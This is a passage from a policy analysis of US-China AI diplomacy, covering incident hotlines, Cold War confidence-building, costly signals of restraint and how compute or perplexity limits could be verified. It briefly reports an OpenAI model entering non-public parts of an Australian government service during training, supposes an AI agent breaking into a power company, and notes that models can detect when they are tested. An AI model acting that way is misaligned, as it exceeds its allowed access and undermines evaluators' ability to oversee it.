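The United Nations General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and both bodies' mandates exclude military AI. The Assembly planned the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is the right form for the uncertainty problem, but one of the two governments that most need to believe its findings has opposed it. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two states to vote against appointing the panel's members.

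China initiated the World AI Cooperation Organization, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan were among them, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which describes the organisation as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system. UN secretary-general António Guterres nevertheless attended the ceremony and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Vietnam and Iran among the states that signed on 31 July.

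By November, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). China's foreign ministry said in the report that it was still working to get the organisation running. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), a notice from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

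These functions address distribution, by giving poorer states better access to AI, but not enforcement. The help on offer is modest so far. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or 1,000 a year between all of them. It is also unclear how much control China will have. According to an analysis on Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, the new body's founding document was not yet public, so outsiders knew little about its structure or membership conditions.

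The AI summits have included both leading powers, the United States and China. At the first, in Britain in 2023, both acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious harm if people misused it or its developers lost control of it. But in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The national institutes do more technical work than the summits, but their network began as a group of American partners, and the American institute has since dropped "safety" from its name.

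The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and its secretary general described it as open to countries anywhere, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024).

### One central body or many

With so many bodies, governments can choose the one that suits them. Koremenos and colleagues describe how the countries with the most patents moved the issue of intellectual property from an existing United Nations agency to the World Trade Organization, because the WTO had better means of enforcement. That move led to stronger rules, but choice among AI bodies could as easily lead to weaker ones, if a state that disliked one body's standards could join another whose standards it preferred.

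Backovsky and Bryson want a central agency that handles both political and technical functions. They attribute the IAEA's success to a secretariat independent enough to contradict the agency's most powerful member. In 2003, for example, its director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no banned weapons in Iraq. But that independence took decades to build and did not stop the war.

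One argument against a single body is that different tasks need different members. A scientific panel is more credible with experts from around the world, whereas inspections of American and Chinese data centres mainly concern two governments. A combined organisation would also let a dispute over one task hold up the rest, as the quarrel over Iran blocked the whole Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in 2026. Separate bodies for science, standards and inspection therefore seem safer than one agency for all three. This argument does not extend to rival bodies for the same task, because if the United States and China each relied on their own group's safety tests, neither would have much reason to trust the other's results.

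### Few members or many

Large forums tend to agree slowly and on very little. Small ones move faster, but some authors whom Maas and Villalobos cite warn that leaving out China in particular could produce a divided and ineffective system. Even a moderately sized group can waste time arguing over whom to admit. At a Tokyo meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, members spent what Backovsky and Bryson call an inordinate amount of time failing to persuade one member to admit another country.

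The number of members matters most when they have to punish cheating by suspending cooperation, because one violation then disrupts cooperation for everyone. Suppose each member has an independent 5% chance of breaking the rules in a given year. The chance of at least one violation that year is just under 10% with two members and 86% with 38, the number of founding members of the Chinese organisation. A limit on frontier AI that depended on this kind of punishment would be unlikely to last with so many members.

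That favours an agreement between the United States and China alone, but they could not ignore other countries for long. Since 2022, about 18% of the world's AI compute has gone to those countries. If the two powers froze their own compute and the rest kept doubling every seven months, the others would catch up in about 15 months. For now, most of those countries depend on American chips, so the United States could slow them by restricting sales, with help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The most workable design is probably a limit that the two governments negotiate and enforce between themselves, supported by a wider group of chip suppliers. Both the suppliers and the countries that had to go without chips would want something in return.

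## Starting with hotlines, incident notices and signals of restraint

The United States and China will probably not agree to limit frontier AI within the next few years, but in the meantime they can lower the risk of an accidental war through confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as setting up a hotline or giving advance notice of a missile test, that make misunderstanding less likely without limiting what either side builds. They usually reveal few secrets, so they largely avoid the trade-off between transparency and security that has held up arms control.

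### How a warning helps

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into an American power company's computers. Officials in Washington may have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. CISS, a security think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rivals who distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

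Suppose the officials initially see a 20% chance that the break-in was deliberate, and think China would report 90% of real accidents and pass off 30% of attacks as accidents. Their estimate of the chance of an attack should fall to about 8% if Beijing calls to report an accident, and rise to about 64% if it doesn't call. A channel that one side leaves unused can therefore make a crisis worse, because the other side treats the silence as evidence of an attack.

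The call is less informative if it is easy to fake. If China would report 90% of attacks as accidents too, a call would leave the estimate at 20%. Callers are more believable if they give details the other side can check, such as which accounts the agent used and when the company shut it down.

Regular contact helps more slowly. Officials who meet every few months learn whom to call, what the other side means by its terms, and how it normally behaves.

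### The Cold War record

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line the following June. Operators tested it every hour. It carried typed messages instead of speech because writing is harder to misunderstand and gives leaders time to think.

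The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. But a hotline cannot stop leaders from lying. When Jimmy Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, a claim Carter called obviously false.

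In the 1971 accidents agreement, each side promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or of unidentified objects on its missile-warning system, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Governments seldom publish incident notices, so it is hard to judge how well they worked. They left a gap, because a false alarm can frighten one side even after the other has cleared it up. In November 1979, for example, data from a training exercise made American computers display a massive Soviet attack. American officers recognised the mistake within minutes, but news of it leaked and Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain of the danger.

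A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia in advance that they would launch a research rocket, but nobody passed the message to the radar crews, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has the best reputation of the three. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement banned acts such as aiming guns at a passing ship in a mock attack, and required ships to signal their intentions. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Nobody can say how much of the decline the agreement caused, since both navies were also gaining experience of operating close together.

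The agreement had advantages that will be hard to reproduce for AI. A captain could see at once whether the other ship had broken a rule, both navies had crews at risk, and sailors discussed seamanship at the annual meetings. Even so, the agreement was better at preventing reckless behavior than deliberate acts of government policy. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

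### Why China often does not answer

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since the late 1990s and a defence telephone link since 2008, but American officials complain that China doesn't answer in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China also cut off several regular military contacts in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and restored them only after a summit in November 2023.

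The trouble with hotlines to China is probably partly organisational, because Chinese officers can say little until the party leadership has settled on a position. A caller in the first hours of a crisis may find nobody with permission to talk. China's reluctance is also partly deliberate. Chinese officials have compared setting up hotlines to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, because they think American ships and aircraft would take more risks near China if both sides had a safe way to manage the results.

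The seat-belt argument, that hotlines encourage governments to take more risks, is plausible. If a hotline halved the chance that an incident led to war, but governments then took three times as many risks, the danger of war would rise by half. The argument applies less well to AI accidents, because a company whose model escapes has not chosen to take a risk in the way a government does when it sends forces near another country's coast. But Chinese leaders' habit of cutting off contact to show displeasure would damage an AI channel as much as a military hotline.

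In September 2026, Chinese and US leaders tried to improve their military links by agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If they sign it, how quickly China answers the next call will be better evidence of whether it works than its text.

### The American and Chinese steps on AI

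An adviser can judge a hotline, incident notice or signal of restraint by asking who is bound by it, what triggers it, who responds and how a breach would be detected. The Incidents at Sea Agreement provides a standard for judging the three main American and Chinese understandings on AI.

| | Who is bound | What triggers it | Who answers | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidents at Sea, 1972** | Both navies | Listed acts at sea | Naval attachés | The other crew sees it |
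| **Nuclear statement, 2024** | Two leaders, politically | A decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody | Probably only after a launch, if at all |
| **Incident channel, 2026** | Both governments | An undefined "incident" | Not public | A concealed incident comes out later |
| **Shenzhen understanding, 2026** | Two leaders, by their word | Military decisions, perhaps only major ones | Nobody | Outsiders could rarely tell |

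#### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy for itself, and China had shown no public wish to do otherwise. The statement was therefore shallow by the measure of treaty depth that Downs and his co-authors proposed. It was still useful because American officials had been asking China for such a commitment and because it gave later negotiators something to extend.

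The statement covers the decision to fire but not the advice that informs it. An officer who has five minutes to decide and sees only what an AI system shows has little real control. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two sides work out which uses neither would accept. It suggests that scholars and retired officers could do the preparatory work in unofficial talks.

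#### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as specialised risk management, while China seemed to want it partly to support better relations in general. The governments then agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. It didn't happen under Biden. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

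Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip controls out of the discussion. Within a week, both governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ in small but significant ways.

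| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **What the channel covers** | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement still used "AI". The difference is probably harmless while American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But either government could avoid reporting an embarrassing accident by arguing that the model involved was not superintelligent.

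The missing definition of an incident is a bigger problem. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, but that the White House did not define "incident" when it announced the agreement. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

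It can be hard to decide which incidents call for a notice. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials could have considered the incident a minor intrusion and kept quiet, while Chinese officials who discovered it might have suspected espionage. The two governments could agree in advance on which of a dozen such cases would require a notice, without revealing anything secret. The company would also have to tell American officials about such an incident before they could warn anyone.

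It is also unclear who would answer an AI hotline. The American end of the 1963 hotline was in the Pentagon, with operators on duty around the clock. The AI talks have grown out of trade diplomacy. China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as a first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry in October when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, its spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported. The trade channel is active and close to both leaders, but finance and commerce officials don't normally handle emergencies at night, and a quarrel over tariffs could close it.

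#### What happened in November

Bessent had described an ambitious agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary did not list those subjects, and a week later neither government had announced a date for the session.

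There seems to be no public record of a separate session of officials in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments may regard that as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met privately. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and that, by Trump's account, they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The meeting produced no published threshold, contact point or testing method.

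The clearest result was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. In a sentence quoted by AsiaOne, he said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule is broader. A drone that loses its radio link and picks its own target would break it, but probably not the second. The Pentagon's spending plans for autonomous warfare suggest that the second rule is closer to what the United States could accept.

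Even the narrow rule is loose and hard to verify. If one officer approves the launch of a thousand drones, a human has been involved, whatever the drones do next. An outside observer cannot tell from a strike whether a person or a program ordered it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the understanding is best treated as a statement of shared concern that officials could turn into rules.

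### Signals that cost something

All these steps require little sacrifice, so a government that secretly planned to dominate its rival could take them too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They aim to reduce the motive for preventive war, which Fearon traced to a rising state's inability to make credible promises.

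Their main tool is the costly signal, which conveys information or changes incentives because the sender bears a loss for it. There are four kinds, which differ in when the state bears the loss and whether its later behaviour affects the size of that loss.

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of later behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk |
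| **Sunk cost** | Now | None | Building a base abroad |
| **Instalment cost** | Later, often in stages | None | Maintaining that base |
| **Reducible cost** | Now | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held in escrow |

Sunk costs are a poor way to signal restraint. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 5 to the United States whatever its intentions, and an aggressive American government could gain another 10 by dominating its rivals afterwards. A restrained government would pay up to 5 for a signal that prevented the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 15. The aggressive government would therefore pay any price the restrained one would, and rivals would learn nothing from the signal. Spreading the cost over instalments fails for the same reason.

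Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they penalize a government for breaking its promise. With these numbers, an escrow deposit of 12 would make even an aggressive government keep its word, since it would lose 12 to gain 10. But it is hard to make the penalty large enough. If AI brought enormous growth and power, a sum that looks huge today might seem trivial to the state that had to forfeit it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Reputation might matter little to a state that no longer needed partners, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival.

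They also describe a type shift problem, where a government's intentions can change. A new president may have different aims, and a sitting president may become more ambitious once domination is possible.

A stronger option would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that cannot or will not help with it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify both that the known models refuse and that there are no secret ones. Patell and Guest suggest a more modest step, which is for developers to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.

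Restraint is easier to demonstrate when the rival is uncertain, as any real rival would be. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if it is, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. The combined chance is 6%. If they would risk a preventive war only above 5%, a signal that lowered the last estimate to 30% would be enough to keep them from doing so, because the combined chance would fall to 4.5%. Ordinary diplomacy might achieve a change of that size. Patell and Guest give little weight to private assurances, which a state can offer whether or not it means them, but they think steady contact gives a rival some evidence about intentions and updates that evidence as governments change.

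### Whether a company's pause counts

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Chinese officials might see the company's delay as restraint by the United States. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

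The delay is a weak signal between states, however. It is a sunk-cost signal, which a company with aggressive aims could also send. Anthropic benefits from the extra time for security work, and smaller-scale research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also cannot make commitments on behalf of its competitors or the American government.

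The pause might still influence Chinese opinion in another way. If Chinese leaders think American warnings about AI are a trick to slow China down, a leading developer that delays its own work gives them a reason to reconsider. A similar delay would become a signal between states if the American government required it, told China beforehand and gave China a way to confirm it.

### Whether talks replace restraint

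Sceptics worry that a dialogue lets both governments look responsible while they go on racing, and American officials have given them reasons to. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". New chip restrictions came just before the Shenzhen summit. Some Chinese commentators have also been cynical, attributing the American interest in talks to fear of losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). The worry has a precedent in the atomic talks of 1946, which American officials continued largely for propaganda.

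Former American officials reply that the talks serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument for an American audience, but it may make Chinese officials more guarded. A commentator quoted in China Daily, a state newspaper, argues more broadly that such cooperation is self-protection rather than a concession, and points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

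The Cold War supports part of each view. Soviet nuclear forces grew enormously in the nine years between the hotline and the first limits on strategic weapons, so contact alone did not stop the build-up. But there is little sign that contact delayed the limits, and the accidents agreement came only eight months before SALT I. The sceptics would have a stronger case if either government had turned down a serious offer to limit AI because talks were already under way, but no such offer is public.

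A stronger criticism is that the current talks are too vague to achieve even their modest aims. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could each name a duty office, agree on a short list of incidents that require a call, and order a monthly test of the line.

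## Writing limits that the other side can check

The United States and China have not yet agreed to any limit on what either can build. A treaty that set one would have to name a quantity to limit, ideally one that rises and falls with the danger and that the other side can measure. In AI, the quantities that outsiders can measure most easily tend to be the worst indicators of the danger.

### What to limit

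Some arms control treaties, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, keep states from acquiring the technology behind a weapon, while others allow the technology but ban making or storing the weapon (Lamberth and Scharre, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). An AI treaty could likewise apply at several points, from the chips to the uses of the finished model.

| What the treaty limits | How closely it tracks the danger | How well a rival can observe it |
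|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Loosely, since most chips never train a frontier model | Well, since chips are physical and few firms make them |
| **Training compute** | Fairly closely, but less so as algorithms improve | Large sites are visible, but what they compute is not |
| **Measured capability** | Most closely, if the tests are good | Poorly, without access to the model |
| **Deployment** | Partly, since it misses models that developers use only in-house | Well for public products, poorly for secret ones |
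| **Particular uses** | Exactly, but only for the uses on the list | Usually only afterwards, if at all |

A cap on chips would mostly affect people who are not building frontier AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

Limits on capability would address the danger directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical method that puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, so a treaty could in principle set a maximum score. But a developer learns the score only after training the model, and models can often detect when they are being tested. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) add that inspectors would need proof that they were testing the right model, and that the science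 of such tests is still at an early stage.

A limit on deployment would disrupt research least. For example, states could require developers to test a model before wide release to see whether it helps people make weapons of mass destruction. But the OpenAI model that entered an Australian government service in June 2026 was still in internal training and evaluation, so a rule about release would not have covered it.

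### Why most proposals choose compute

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and a handful of companies control the supply of those chips. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose compute accounting, in which a state shows that all its large-scale use of AI chips is for permitted work. They considered accounting for electricity or algorithms instead, but these have many more uses outside AI.

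The scale of a training run also makes it hard to hide. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and perhaps 40% of that during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, would use about 32,000 H100s for three months. That is roughly 40% of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, which outsiders have already measured from satellite images.

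Diverting nuclear material leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but someone can misuse chips without removing any, so the common comparison between chips and uranium is imperfect. A bomb also physically requires a minimum amount of nuclear material, while nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute needed to make a dangerous model.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ after one year and fewer than 3 × 10²⁴ after two. If bomb-making improved as fast, the roughly 8 kg of plutonium needed for a bomb would fall to about 1.3 kg after one year and 0.2 kg after two.

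*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. It also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore not have stopped most of that year's Claude models. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

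Anthropic has advised regulators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the advice more credible, but a lower threshold is harder to check. A run of that size needs only about 3,200 H100s for three months, or about 0.1% of the compute that ChinaTalk attributes to China, and ChinaTalk's estimate could be off by more than a million H100 equivalents.

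In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, and Nesov guesses that the strongest ones used more. If one of those took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

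Nesov is probably right for now, and Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the disclosure weakens the case for a treaty that bans every training run above a compute threshold and ignores the rest. Compute would work better as a trigger for inspection. A developer whose run crossed the threshold would have to let inspectors test the model. Governments could set the threshold well below the level they consider dangerous, because a harmless model that crossed it would be inspected rather than banned.

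### The perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed on 22 November that developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure closer to ability, and use it with other measurements to set common limits (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would promise not to pass each limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 20 means the predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely pieces, so a lower number is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

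OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

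Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it improves when developers find better pretraining algorithms as well as when they buy more chips. For this reason, an employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, considers it a much better basis than compute alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Kaplan replied with three objections. The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The figures from his post, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, include these OpenAI models:

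| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |
| **o3** | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o3 is the most capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of the company's progress in that period.

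Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift its loss by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a study of 19 models, found that differences in how models divide text into pieces can change perplexity by up to 21.6%. OpenAI's whole improvement in loss, from 0.99 to 0.76, is a fall in perplexity of about 21%. The study used other models and another text, but the comparison shows that differences in method could easily hide whether a developer had crossed a treaty limit.

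His last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept much of this criticism but still support the proposal. They think a third party could prepare a shared test text fairly easily, but competent auditors would have to examine how each company trained its models. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using, and that capabilities could jump if the limit lapsed or someone stole the algorithms. Even so, they expect a flawed standard to slow progress somewhat, and they think improving an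 existing standard would be easier than creating one.

That view is reasonable for an agreement between American companies but less convincing for a treaty with China, because a rival cannot observe perplexity from outside. Inspectors would need to run the model and have some assurance that the developer had no better one elsewhere. Perplexity could still be one of the tests that a large training run triggers.

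### What each layer of checking can establish

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Their paper describes six layers, or largely independent ways of doing both. Three rely on people and three on technical checks of what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on inspecting data centres. The following list combines these proposals with ordinary declarations.

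| Layer | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | What each side says it has and does | Could start at once |
| **National intelligence** | Whether there are signs of undeclared sites or projects | Already in use |
| **Chip counting** | How many AI chips a site has and whether they stay there | Manual counts could start at once, but chips that report their own location need better security |
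| **Inspection of data centres** | Whether a site matches its declaration | Could start at once, if governments allow it |
| **Checks on workloads** | What the chips have computed | Needs years of development |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Whether staff know of a breach | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how well it would work |

Declarations prove little alone, but the other layers of verification depend on having declarations to check. Companies have begun to publish some of the information that declarations would contain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents.

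National intelligence is the natural starting point for rivals because governments can use it without the other side's consent. But a government that accuses its rival may be unable to show others the evidence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public sources as a supplement, because these can locate a large data centre but cannot show what it is doing.

Scher and Thiergart propose counting chips by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and one training run can span several sites. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to confirm that they stayed there. This would require no new technology, and export controls make it easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries.

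Checking workloads is the difficult part. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches. Security features inside chips could log what the chips do, devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with what the operator declared, and sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the declared work in a small data centre that both sides trust. The features inside chips could eventually be the most precise, while some of the external devices could be added to existing hardware. None of the three approaches would yet withstand a state determined to defeat it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one kind of secure add-on processor could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

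Lowering a threshold to keep up with better algorithms requires more precise measurements. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, and a campus with Horinger's capacity has about 710 million a year. Inspectors would have to account for about 90% of the campus's chip-hours to rule out such a run, and about 99% to rule out one of 10²⁵ operations.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can cover any kind of breach. Their success depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are. A large secret training programme would involve many engineers, but a government can make it very dangerous for them to talk to foreigners.

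Even inspectors invited by a company may not be allowed to report everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open inspection of a leading laboratory. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Governments under a treaty would face a trade-off between transparency and security, and would be at least as protective of their information. A rival might then have to accept an inspector's verdict without seeing the reasons for it, which is an argument for letting both sides help choose the inspectors.

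### How the layers combine

Treaties usually rely on several checks at once. AMC Insights (2026), a series from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties with 99 compliance mechanisms, an average of three each.

If an AI treaty had three independent layers of verification, each with a 50% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that all three would miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Together they would detect 87.5% of breaches. That would be more than enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma where racing alone is worth 5, since inspectors need to catch only a third of cheaters in time. It would fall just short of the 89% needed when racing alone is worth 20.

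In practice, layers of verification are not independent, because whatever hides a breach from one tends to hide it from the others. A state that keeps its programme small and secret leaves less for satellites to detect and fewer employees who could reveal it. Several layers may also rely on the same declaration or on sensors from the same manufacturer.

For example, suppose half of all breaches are careless and half are well hidden. Each layer detects 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the hidden ones, which is still 50% on average. Together, three layers catch nearly all the careless breaches but only 27% of the hidden ones, or about 64% overall. A fourth layer like these would add only about four percentage points, while replacing one of the three with a check that detects half of each type of breach would add about 16.

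Layers also help only where they overlap. If three layers cover declared data centres but only one can detect an undeclared site, a state that builds a secret site faces a 50% chance of detection, however good the other two are. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by its weakest part. By that standard, searching for undeclared chips probably deserves more money than developing a better sensor for declared ones.

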